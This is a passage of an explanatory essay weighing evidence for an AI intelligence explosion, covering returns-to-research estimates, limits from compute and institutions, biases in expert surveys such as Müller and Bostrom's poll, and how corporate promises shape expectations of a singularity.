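| First | 1.00 years | 1.00 years |
| Second | 0.79 | 1.19 |
| Third | 0.63 | 1.41 |
| Fourth | 0.50 | 1.68 |
| Fifth | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| Tenth | 0.13 | 4.76 |
| First ten together | 4.4 years | 24.6 years |
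| All, without end | 4.8 years | no limit |

At r = 1.5, infinitely many doublings fit into less than five years. No real process could do this, because every task requires some minimum amount of computation and chips can perform only so many operations a second. As software approaches those limits, r must fall below 1 and growth must stop accelerating. Nobody knows how far away the limits are, and the distance determines how extreme the growth could get. In the example, the first ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient and take 4.4 years, while the next ten take only five months more. If a thousandfold improvement is the most that's possible, those faster doublings never happen.

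Progress can still be fast if r is below 1. Forethought considers a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month because automation has just added a huge number of researchers. Each doubling then takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year.

The model also leaves out intelligence. As Ord observes, it describes a growing number of AI researchers of fixed ability, so "labour explosion" would be a better name. He treats the model as a lower bound, because AI systems could also use their research time to become cleverer. That is reasonable, but even a well-measured r would not directly support Chalmers's claim about superintelligence.

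### How much research AI already does

The model applies fully only when AI does all the research. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI and Anthropic staff and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, collect the evidence on how close that is. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. In 2023 the best systems could do AI research tasks that take an expert seconds, and the best systems now complete tasks that take hours or days. If that trend continues, they will be able to complete projects that take an expert several months by mid-2028.

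These figures come from companies that sell AI, and the 26 percent implies only a modest speed-up. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at the same pace as before, research would speed up by about a third. If AI takes over a share s of the working time, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/(1 − s), which is fivefold at 80 percent, tenfold at 90 percent and a hundredfold at 99 percent. Most of the acceleration would therefore come from automating the last and probably hardest tasks, and we would expect modest gains so far whether or not an explosion is coming.

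The best evidence about those hardest tasks is less favourable to AI. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), from the evaluation project CRUX, describes an experiment in which AI agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. For each question, they had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers may have judged the agents' work against their own answers. The test also took place before OpenAI released GPT-6 in September. Even so, it examined an assumption behind the models of an explosion, that AI can decide what to try as well as carry it out.

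### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates of r that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made from the history of three subfields of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, and progress accelerates when r is above 1. The 90 percent credible intervals are much wider: 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last excludes values below 1, where progress fizzles. Forethought reports earlier estimates of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range that also extends below 1, and 0.8 for computer chess.

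Chan and colleagues then work out how quickly progress would accelerate if AI did all the research. They use the equation

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ,

in which A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find, and λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers working at the same time. The returns to research effort are r = λ/β. With full automation, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(λ−β). The average estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software then takes about 76 percent as long as the last. After eight or nine doublings, progress is ten times as fast as at the start. They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, roughly today's pace, and the total comes to about 17 months. From then on, five weeks would bring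 as much progress as a year does now.

The value of λ looks wrong. At 1.40, ten times as many researchers would make 25 times as much progress (10^1.4 ≈ 25). Yet Chan and colleagues warn that additional researchers duplicate each other's work, which would put λ below 1. If λ is 1 and r stays at its average of about 1.4, the tenfold speed-up takes roughly 23 months instead of 17, which makes little difference. But if β stays at 1.01 with λ still at 1, r is 0.99 and progress does not accelerate. Finding out which is closer to the truth would require fitting the historical data again.

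The data are also biased in favour of an explosion. Some of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers may have come from computing power, which grew alongside research effort in the past but would stay fixed in a software explosion. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and this could bias them against an explosion.

The 17-month calculation is also cautious in starting from today's pace of research. Dividing the number of tokens (pieces of text) that OpenAI can generate in a day by the number a model uses to do a researcher's day of work gives about 20 million AI researchers, with a tenfold margin of error either way. If expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models, research could jump ahead on the day automation is complete, which the calculation doesn't include.

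Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one year. Tom Davidson is also one of Chan's coauthors and worked on Forethought's study, so this estimate is not independent support. An explosion of that size would also be much milder than the word "singularity" suggests.

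### Compute, data, tasks and time

The equation assumes that only researchers are scarce. Chan and colleagues consider four other things that might be scarce and describe the evidence on them as mixed or missing.

Computing power is probably the most important constraint. Researchers find better software by running experiments, and experiments need chips. If useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms would not solve this by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the same proportion. If small experiments reliably show what will work at large scale, the problem mostly disappears. Researchers can already make some predictions from very small models, but no one has shown how generally this works.

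Training data might also run out, because the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. AI systems can improve at AI research without more text more easily than they can in most fields, because an agent can change a program, run it and measure the result. In biology, the equivalent test may take months in a laboratory. An intelligence explosion could therefore produce a system that is brilliant at AI research but mediocre at biology, which is the sort of weak correlation between abilities that Chalmers allowed for.

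Some tasks may be hard to automate. One theoretical model shows that AI could still set off an explosion if automation spreads fast enough through both software and hardware research. There is no empirical data on which tasks these will be, although the CRUX experiment suggests that choosing and answering open-ended questions may be one.

Finally, training a leading model can take three months or more, no matter how many researchers are waiting for it. Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the "generation time". He proves that growth can reach infinity only if this time shrinks towards zero fast enough, so any minimum, however short, makes a mathematical singularity impossible.

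A minimum training time prevents the level of AI capability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but growth could still be very fast. As an extreme example, suppose each generation adds the square of the current level, so that a level of 2 becomes 2 + 4 = 6. Starting from 1, the next five levels are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. With three months per generation, the level would be more than three million times higher after fifteen months. Developers may also avoid the delay by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training.

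### Diminishing returns and the burden of proof

Thorstad grants that AI may reach human level but disputes the claim that its growth would then keep accelerating. He thinks sustained accelerating growth is so unusual that anyone who predicts it needs "correspondingly extraordinary evidence". Until that evidence exists, he would give the singularity hypothesis a low probability.

The strength of evidence needed depends on the claim. Thorstad is attacking the idea that AI will become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and the evidence for that is nowhere near sufficient. The claim that AI research will temporarily become ten times as fast is smaller, but it still requires r to stay above 1 while software becomes about 360 times as efficient (2 to the power of 8.5), so Thorstad's warning against extending a local trend also applies to it. However, at the threefold yearly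 gain that Genewein and colleagues report, algorithms became more than 50,000 times as efficient over the past decade. Software progress has therefore already continued over a much wider range than the projection needs, although growing computing power contributed to it.

His main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find as the easy ones are used up. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues documented this across several industries. In their best-known case, the number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by the end this took eighteen times as much research effort as at the start. Thorstad adds that a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. AI systems doing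 research would face the same difficulty, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

Bloom's chip figures, however, imply that r was about 5, well above 1, even though research productivity fell dramatically. Transistor numbers doubled every two years for 43 years, which is about 21 doublings, while research effort rose eighteenfold, which is a little over four. That is roughly five doublings of output for each doubling of input. No explosion followed because people still had to design each new chip, and the supply of people and money grew slowly. Even with the same diminishing returns, the outcome might have been very different if every better chip had automatically added more chip designers.

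Bloom's measure of input includes equipment as well as labour, so the figure for researchers alone would be lower. Drug research would also give a much worse result than chips. The study therefore establishes that diminishing returns are normal, which the feedback model already assumes, but not whether they are strong enough in AI software to stop an explosion. Thorstad acknowledges that many models of an explosion include falling research productivity, but he expects even a slow decline to add up over many cycles. He is right if r falls as software improves, and estimates that treat r as a constant would not account for that.

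He also argues that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. His examples include chess and Go ratings, weather forecasts and protein folding. The game ratings are a poor example because their scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Chalmers had anticipated this problem, noting that his argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another. The weather forecasts are harder to dismiss, and they suggest that in some fields enormous increases in computing bring modest practical improvements.

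Thorstad also objects that bottlenecks could limit growth. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest cannot change, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. This limit is a serious obstacle to runaway growth over many orders of magnitude, but it is just about compatible with the tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues project.

### Human and organisational limits

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept more of the case for rapid progress than critics usually do. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, call it transformative and take self-improvement seriously enough to test for it through CRUX. But they argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will determine how fast AI transforms society. Two of them defended a similar view earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as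 Normal Technology* (2025), where "normal" includes inventions as important as electricity.

Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may well find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. They ask whether computer simulation or better institutions could shorten the trials. Making those changes would take time and political agreement, and a superintelligence in a data centre would not provide either.

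Believers in an intelligence explosion can accept all of this because, as Chan and colleagues point out, AI developers can use improved software for further research almost immediately. Chan and colleagues also concede that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen without the accelerating change that Clark and the Collisons call a singularity. The argument from Kapoor and colleagues challenges the expectation that the whole economy will be transformed within months, but not the expectation of a sudden improvement in AI alone.

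AI companies are organisations too, however. Their staff choose goals, divide up the computers and decide which results to trust, and the time this takes limits the speed of research. A company could remove this limit by handing those decisions to AI, but Chan and colleagues warn that people would then lose the opportunity, and eventually the expertise, to notice when something goes wrong. Whether human decisions continue to limit the speed of research is partly a choice, so measurements of r cannot predict it.

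Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI's impressive coding results are weak evidence of how well it can do the part of research that matters most for an explosion. Their evidence so far is mainly early results, including the two rejected papers, and they plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

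### Data and judgement

Of Chalmers's three claims, the claim that AI will reach human level now has the most data behind it. In 2010 he had to argue from brains and evolution, but people can now measure which research tasks AI completes, how long those tasks take an expert and how quickly the number of completed tasks grows. Extending the trend to the remaining open-ended tasks requires judgement.

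The evidence for the step from there to superintelligence is only indirect. Estimates of r concern software efficiency, and there is no accepted scale for how much more intelligent one machine is than another. The efficiency estimates also need better evidence. Chan and colleagues take theirs from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 post by Ho and Whitfill, which concludes that the data are weak and the models misspecified. One reader of the post doubted that better estimates of r would address the central question, and preferred to study what stops AI from doing particular research tasks, such as its need for many examples or its inability to keep learning on the job.

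The largest unknown about speed is whether research can keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips. AI companies could help answer this by publishing how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report this. Laboratories cannot measure the chance that a war, a law or a change of mind stops the process, and everyone who gives a date for the singularity has made a judgement about that chance, usually without saying so.

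## How expert opinion is selected and repeated

Few people can check an estimate of r themselves, so most people who want to know whether a singularity is coming rely on experts. Expert opinion reaches them in four steps. Someone decides who counts as an expert, some of those experts answer a survey, a pollster reduces their answers to a few numbers, and other people quote the numbers. Each step can hide some of the disagreement, even if everyone involved is honest, so a contested forecast can look like a consensus.

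### Whom Müller and Bostrom asked

Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 poll is useful to study because they published results for each group of experts as well as the totals. They invited about 550 people: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy of AI that Müller organised, participants in two AGI conferences that they hosted in Oxford in 2012, members of a Greek association of AI researchers, and the 100 most cited living authors in AI. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a lower bar than the one AI Impacts later used.

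The table gives the response and the median answers. The last column assumes that HLMI exists.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Even chance of HLMI | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 55% |
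| 100 most cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 50% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 75% |

People who knew the pollsters were much more likely to answer. The two conference groups made up 36 percent of those invited but 68 percent of those who replied. People from the AGI conferences, who had gathered because they thought researchers should pursue human-level AI directly, made up 20 percent of those invited and 42 percent of those who replied.

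Asking a different group could have produced a very different result. At a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years of AI research, the organisers asked the audience when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 41 percent said it would take more than fifty years and another 41 percent said it would never happen. Simulating every aspect of intelligence is harder than doing most jobs, which explains some of the difference. The organisers never published these votes, and we know them only because Müller and Bostrom obtained them and printed them beside their own results.

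Some people refused to take part because they rejected the subject. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of AI who had given a keynote speech at Müller's conference, replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 non-respondents at random and urged them by personal email to answer. Three did, and their answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later than respondents did. The pollsters acknowledged that three answers were too few to settle the matter. The check also could not capture the views of people like Dreyfus, who would have refused a second time.

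### What the totals hide

All four groups gave HLMI even odds by some year between 2040 and 2050, so the choice of groups had little effect on the date, but it had a large effect on the forecast of superintelligence. Without the AGI conferences, the combined median for that forecast would have been between 50 and 60 percent instead of 75, because a combined median always lies between the lowest and highest medians of the groups it includes.

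The averaging also removed some of the doubt. Müller and Bostrom reported a median estimate of a 90 percent chance of HLMI by 2075, but they left out the answers of 28 of the 170 respondents, who said they would never put the chance that high. Counting "never" as later than any year would have moved the median beyond 2075.

At the end of their paper, Müller and Bostrom warn that they wanted to "gauge the perception, not to get well-founded predictions". In the next paragraph they write that the experts think superintelligence "is likely to come in a few decades". The most cited authors in the survey did not think so. Their median answers were a 90 percent chance of HLMI by 2070 and a 50 percent chance that superintelligence would follow within thirty years. Someone who held both views would put the chance of both happening at 45 percent (0.9 × 0.5). Readers can work this out from the paper,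 but anyone who quotes only the summary will repeat the stronger claim.

### From the poll to Bostrom's book

Müller and Bostrom avoided words such as "singularity" in their questions so that respondents would not connect the poll with a particular movement. But when they invited the most cited authors, they told them that the results would appear in Bostrom's next book and gave its title, *Superintelligence*. In that book, Bostrom relied on such polls rather than on trends in technology. Fisher and Severini argue that the polls hid the singularity movement's influence on the experts' answers and gave the resulting predictions "an air of scientific credibility".

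The critics' evidence is weaker than it looks when applied to the predicted dates for human-level AI. They point out that 68 percent of respondents came from the pollsters' own conferences, but this includes the philosophy conference, whose participants were often critical of grand claims about AI. If belief in a singularity had produced the early dates, the most cited authors should have given much later ones than the participants from the AGI conferences, but the difference was only ten years. The two groups also disagreed about how to build such a machine, with 46 percent of the AGI participants and none of the most cited authors choosing whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software) as one of the most promising approaches. It is hard to attribute similar dates from such different groups to one movement.

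Agreement on 2040 does not make the date reliable. Müller and Bostrom note that AI forecasts tend to fall about 25 years ahead no matter when people make them, and 2040 was 27 years away in 2013.

Fisher and Severini's claim is better supported for superintelligence, where the AGI participants did raise the overall figure. A percentage also doesn't show the reasoning behind it. Modis could attack the law of accelerating returns that Kurzweil defended, but nobody can attack the unstated reasoning behind an anonymous answer of 90 percent. The respondent may have relied on Kurzweil's law, on Good's argument or on a hunch. However, Bostrom did not depend on the poll for the step to superintelligence, since he also argued at length in his book for how an intelligence explosion might happen.

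Critics can make a forecast sound firmer too. Fisher and Severini write that Bostrom concluded human-level AI was likely by the middle of the century, if not considerably sooner. Bostrom had written only that it had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by then, and some chance of coming considerably sooner or much later. He also warned against reading too much into the polls.

Bostrom had helped run a poll and written the book that made it famous, and his own opinion later became the test of whether a forecast about AGI had come true. One question in a 2022 forecasting tournament asked when Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. The superforecasters' median answer gave this a 20.5 percent chance by 2050.

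### How a vote share became a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel avoids several of these problems. The institute recruited 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. But *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's first report, contained an error that shows how easily a summary can change the meaning of a result.

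The report said that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance that by 2030 the world would most resemble a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. But the institute had asked what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios in 2030 as the best description of events, not how likely the rapid scenario was.

The two numbers can be far apart. Consider an expert who gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance. She expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15 percent to choose it even if it doesn't, because people will disagree about the labels. The share she should expect is

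0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.225,

or about 23 percent. Another expert gives rapid progress a 30 percent chance, but expects only 70 percent of the panel to recognise it and 3 percent to choose it wrongly. He should also answer 23 percent (0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.231). So the published figure is compatible with a probability of 10 percent, 30 percent or something else.

Readers noticed the mistake, and the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The correction cannot fully fix the result, because some panelists had also misread the question. At least one superforecaster admitted to giving a probability of rapid progress instead. Copies of the first version are still online.

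The institute sensibly chose a question whose forecasts can be scored. People in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but they can count the panel's votes. The institute could also have asked people directly how likely they thought each scenario was, as several of the same researchers did in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). In that study, the average economist gave a 61.4 percent chance to moderate or rapid progress combined.

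The names of the scenarios can also mislead. Murphy and colleagues described "slow" progress as a plateau near current levels, yet the slow scenario included AI that could do half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots that could unload dishwashers in some homes. Anyone who expected less could choose only this scenario, so readers would count them as expecting "slow progress".

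In February 2026, Good Judgment made a similar complaint in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. It said the institute's blog post had left out qualifications that were in the institute's full report on when AI would match superforecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its complaint is also about reducing many careful answers to one sentence.

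### When language models repeat the polls

AI systems can now repeat expert opinion in a way that looks like new evidence. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' 2023 question about the risk of human extinction or similar disempowerment, word for word. The models' median answer was 10.0 percent, and the middle 90 percent of their answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. The 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question gave a median of 5 percent, and the middle 90 percent of their answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

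The models' answers therefore appear to agree on a question that divides human experts. Kauk does not treat these answers as independent judgements. About 18 percent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and the question and its published answers may have been in the training data. The answers are not simply copies of the researchers' median, but a 10 percent risk is a familiar figure in this debate. Grace and colleagues had reported that between 38 and 51 percent of researchers, depending on the wording, put the chance of such an outcome at 10 percent or more.

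Copying may not be the whole explanation. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7 percent for the cheapest to 13 percent for the most expensive. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether their answers stay near 10 percent. Until someone does this, a reader who treats the models' 10 percent as further evidence alongside the researchers' estimates is probably counting some of the same opinions twice.

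The study is about catastrophe, but people also publish dates for AGI and superintelligence, and models learn from those too.

### Ten believers, two opinions

Suppose ten people expect AGI soon, but five took the view from one author and five from another. A listener had given AGI soon a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4. The listener thinks each author is three times as likely to predict AGI soon if it is coming soon as if it isn't. If the two authors reached their views independently, their predictions together multiply the odds by 3 × 3 = 9. The odds become 9 to 4, a probability of 69 percent.

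A listener who mistakes the ten followers for independent experts will multiply the odds by 3 ten times, a factor of 59,049, which raises the probability to 99.99 percent. Because the ten people represent only two independent opinions, this mistake turns a reasonable suspicion into near certainty, although nobody lied or learned anything new.

Pollsters usually average forecasts instead of multiplying odds, and then double counting makes the average look more precise than it is. If n forecasts are equally reliable and the errors of any two have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

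n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. Ten people form 45 pairs, and in the example 20 of those pairs share an author. The average correlation is 20/45, or 0.44, and the formula gives exactly 2. With a correlation of 0.5, even 241 forecasts would be worth only about two. Nobody knows the real correlation for Kauk's models or for human experts.

Publishing a poll can make experts' later forecasts more correlated. A researcher who would have said 2060 might read that experts expect high-level machine intelligence in 2040 and answer 2050 in the next poll. If many researchers do this, the next poll will show an earlier date and closer agreement, and commentators may attribute both to technical progress. None of the large surveys measured how often this happens.

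### A community with its own institutions

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, study how one group came to share ideas about advanced AI. They call it an "epistemic community", a group with common values and methods of producing knowledge. The group grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in today's decisions.

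They examine four activities that hold the community together: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They illustrate these with an imaginary computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about AI and takes a job at a company that builds language models. This student might later answer a survey as an AI expert, and the pollster could not tell that the student's views began with Bostrom's book. The example is plausible, but it does not show how many researchers followed this path.

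Money helped the community grow. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to organisations, research and media projects through the FTX Future Fund. The fund collapsed with his company that year, but Ahmed and colleagues found that the community continued to thrive. Its members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so a lawmaker who consults someone from each may hear the same view three times and mistake it for independent agreement.

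Others have warned of the risks of this closeness. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points to the community's reliance on trust and reputation, the danger that everyone will think alike, and the large influence of a small group on policy. It proposes that researchers publish their materials so that outsiders can check their claims. In *aog's Shortform*, the LessWrong forum user aog called people's views on AGI "suspiciously correlated", as if they had spread through social networks more than through independent reasoning.

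The same post also defends such groups, arguing that new ideas often need people who develop them together. The community's separation from universities doesn't prove poor judgement either. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* raises the concern that the field gave up some of academia's strengths, but it also notes that university laboratories could have afforded to develop GPT, the model family behind ChatGPT, but did not, and OpenAI developed it in 2018.

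Ahmed and colleagues explain how the community maintains and spreads its beliefs, but any successful science does much the same. The funding doesn't prove bias either. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, helped fund the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

### Why trusting experts can be reasonable

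Nobody has time to check every claim, and people who work on AI know more about it than most. Fisher and Severini accept that it makes sense to defer to AI researchers on technical questions, such as whether a method will keep improving with more computing power. They doubt that technical skill helps as much with questions about how technology changes over decades. An AI researcher may be good at predicting what next year's models will do but no better than an economist or a historian at predicting how society will respond.

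Specialists usually choose a field because they find its central claims credible, so people who study AGI tend to take it seriously. That alone is no reason to distrust them. If the case for AGI is good, it will draw careful people to the subject, but we would expect a field full of believers even if the belief were merely fashionable.

Agreement among people who have read the same book can be evidence for its argument if they read it critically. A reader who would accept every sound argument and half of the unsound ones is twice as likely to be convinced by a sound argument as by an unsound one, so their agreement is some evidence, whereas agreement from someone who would accept any argument is none. Ten critical readers of the same book still provide weaker evidence than ten independent experts, because they are likely to miss the same mistakes.

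Self-selection affects sceptics too. Dreyfus declined the questionnaire because he thought all work in AI had failed and that talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided. People who dismiss AGI early seldom spend years studying it, so they may never encounter the best arguments for it. Polling more of these people would make a survey more representative, but not necessarily more accurate.

Track records are a better test because they do not depend on why people entered the field. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined forecasts by a group that leaned heavily towards early dates. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecasts for tests related to AI research were still mostly accurate. This is good evidence that they understood the near future of AI,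 but predicting test scores a year ahead is much easier than predicting an intelligence explosion, on which nobody has a track record.

Another test is to ask superforecasters, who are not chosen for their interest in AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, their median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'. The institute's first report also found few differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. Of 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant, or 7.8 percent, when chance alone would produce about 5 percent. The early dates are therefore unlikely to come mainly from enthusiasts who choose AI as a career.

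These groups may still have read the same polls and commentary, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) tried to reduce this problem by asking 17 safety experts to reason from their own picture of the world rather than defer to others, and their views were more divided than an outsider might have guessed. Larger surveys could ask each respondent which sources a forecast depends on. The Forecasting Research Institute already has 1.7 million words of written reasons from its first three rounds, enough to start counting how many forecasts trace back to the same few authors.

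## How companies, investors and governments act on the expectation

People can also come to expect a singularity because others already act as if one were coming. A company that expects superintelligence builds data centres, its rivals build more to keep up, and officials write policies for the systems that might result. Onlookers can take this activity as evidence that a singularity is coming, although none of it tests the arguments for an intelligence explosion.

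### How a promise becomes a requirement

The *sociology of expectations* is the study of how statements about future technology attract money, people and rules, and so change what gets built. Harro van Lente described the basic sequence in his 1993 thesis, *Promising Technology*. Researchers promise that a technology will do something valuable. If funders accept the promise, they provide money and staff and protect the work from demands for immediate results. In return they expect delivery, so what the researchers said could be done becomes a list of tasks they must complete by set deadlines.

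Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente reviewed the research on such cases in a 2006 article. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, summarises their main point, which is that promising a technology attracts the investment, talent and legitimacy that make the promise more likely to come true. The promise also makes doubts harder to act on. A manager who stops believing has to cancel contracts and reassign staff, and will look foolish if a competitor succeeds, so he or she may carry on just because everyone else seems likely to.

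Moore's law is the classic example of companies acting on an expectation of progress. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later cofounded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade, and in 1975 he changed the interval to two years. From the 1990s, chipmakers and their suppliers published joint roadmaps that turned the trend into technical targets for particular years. Companies expected to fall behind if they planned for slower progress, because they assumed their competitors would meet the targets. The doubling continued partly because companies kept paying for the growing research effort that Bloom and his colleagues measured.

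Engineers could count transistors to check whether they had met the target, but AI companies have no agreed way to tell whether they are on schedule for AGI. The doubling of transistor counts also had to be physically possible. Britain and France built Concorde expecting supersonic travel to become normal, but it never did.

The sociologist Robert Merton called a belief that brings about its own truth a self-fulfilling prophecy. In his example, which Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, applies to AI, customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money, and the bank fails. A little algebra shows how far this can go. Let p be the probability that people give to an event, and f(p) its actual probability once they have acted on that belief. A forecast is accurate only where f(p) = p. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving by some date if nobody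 expects it, because nobody pays for it, and a 70 percent chance if everyone is certain. If the chance rises steadily in between,

f(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p,

and the accurate forecast is 25 percent. A forecaster who persuades everyone that the chance is 50 percent raises it to 40. The exaggeration has partly come true, and the forecaster can point to real progress as support for it.

Belief alone can cause a bank run, but an intelligence explosion also depends on facts that belief can't change. Confidence can attract funding for laboratories and chips, which makes the second of the four claims, that people will build human-level AI, more likely to be true and can bring the date forward. But confidence doesn't make ideas easier to find, so it doesn't affect r, the returns to research effort.

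### Two essays by chief executives

Barkett studies how company leaders present such promises. His main concept is the *sociotechnical imaginary*, a shared, publicly performed picture of a desirable future that people expect a technology to bring. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the concept to describe governments, such as South Korea's when it promoted nuclear power. Barkett applies it to private companies, which don't answer to voters for the futures they promote.

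His sample consists of two essays from autumn 2024: Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, of about 1,000 words, and *Machines of Loving Grace*, of about 10,000, by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Barkett uses critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading that examines how wording, framing and omissions support someone's authority. He first reads each essay separately and then looks for what they share despite their different styles. He finds four rhetorical moves in both:

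- *Self-exemption*: the writer disowns the role of prophet and then takes it up. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", then goes on to predict doubled lifespans and the elimination of most cancer.
- *Teleological naturalisation*: the writer presents decisions by particular companies as the next stage of history. Altman moves from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to "the path to the Intelligence Age".
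- *Qualified acknowledgment*: the writer admits a risk without letting it change the conclusion. Altman concedes that jobs will change, then remarks that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter.
- *Implicit indispensability*: the writer makes the company seem necessary without mentioning its business. Neither essay discusses competitors or revenue, and "we" slides between humanity and the company.

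Teleological naturalisation is the closest to presuming a singularity, because a reader who accepts the sequence of ages also accepts that the next one is coming, without seeing a reason why it must come.

Barkett is less convincing about why the essays are so similar. He argues that the two companies' position pushes their leaders to write this way, because rivals would otherwise have reason to sound different. He admits that imitation and shared market pressures may also contribute, and that he has no comparable company that writes differently. Two essays are too few to separate these explanations. Some of the moves are also hard to avoid, since a writer who ignores the risks looks careless, and one who admits them but remains optimistic has made a qualified acknowledgment. Amodei lists five things that could limit what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the physical world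 and a shortage of data. Barkett calls this a real analytical effort, but still concludes that it serves to make the optimism look reasoned. A comparison with essays by, say, the heads of drug companies would help show how common these moves are.

Barkett says that his method does not show whether readers are persuaded. Public First's polling on superintelligence and economic growth gives some reason to doubt that the American public is persuaded, though investors and officials may have been more receptive.

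### Promises that are hard to check

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI is the subject of "deep hype", which he defines as long-term overpromising about the transformation of civilisation, with the results placed so far into an undefined future that nobody can check them now. In ordinary hype, investors tend to hurry in before an opportunity closes and move on when the product disappoints. Deep hype persists because people don't agree on what AGI is, what it would be for, when it will arrive or what it would be worth, and they know even less about its effects on government, the economy and human survival.

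A vague promise has commercial advantages. Investors with different hopes can all support it, and its promoters can redefine it after a disappointment. Belsunces Gonçalves contrasts this with a narrow technology such as insulin, where failure is obvious and harder to recover from. Venture capital suits vague promises because venture capitalists fund many companies that have no immediate profit, in the hope that a few will grow enormously.

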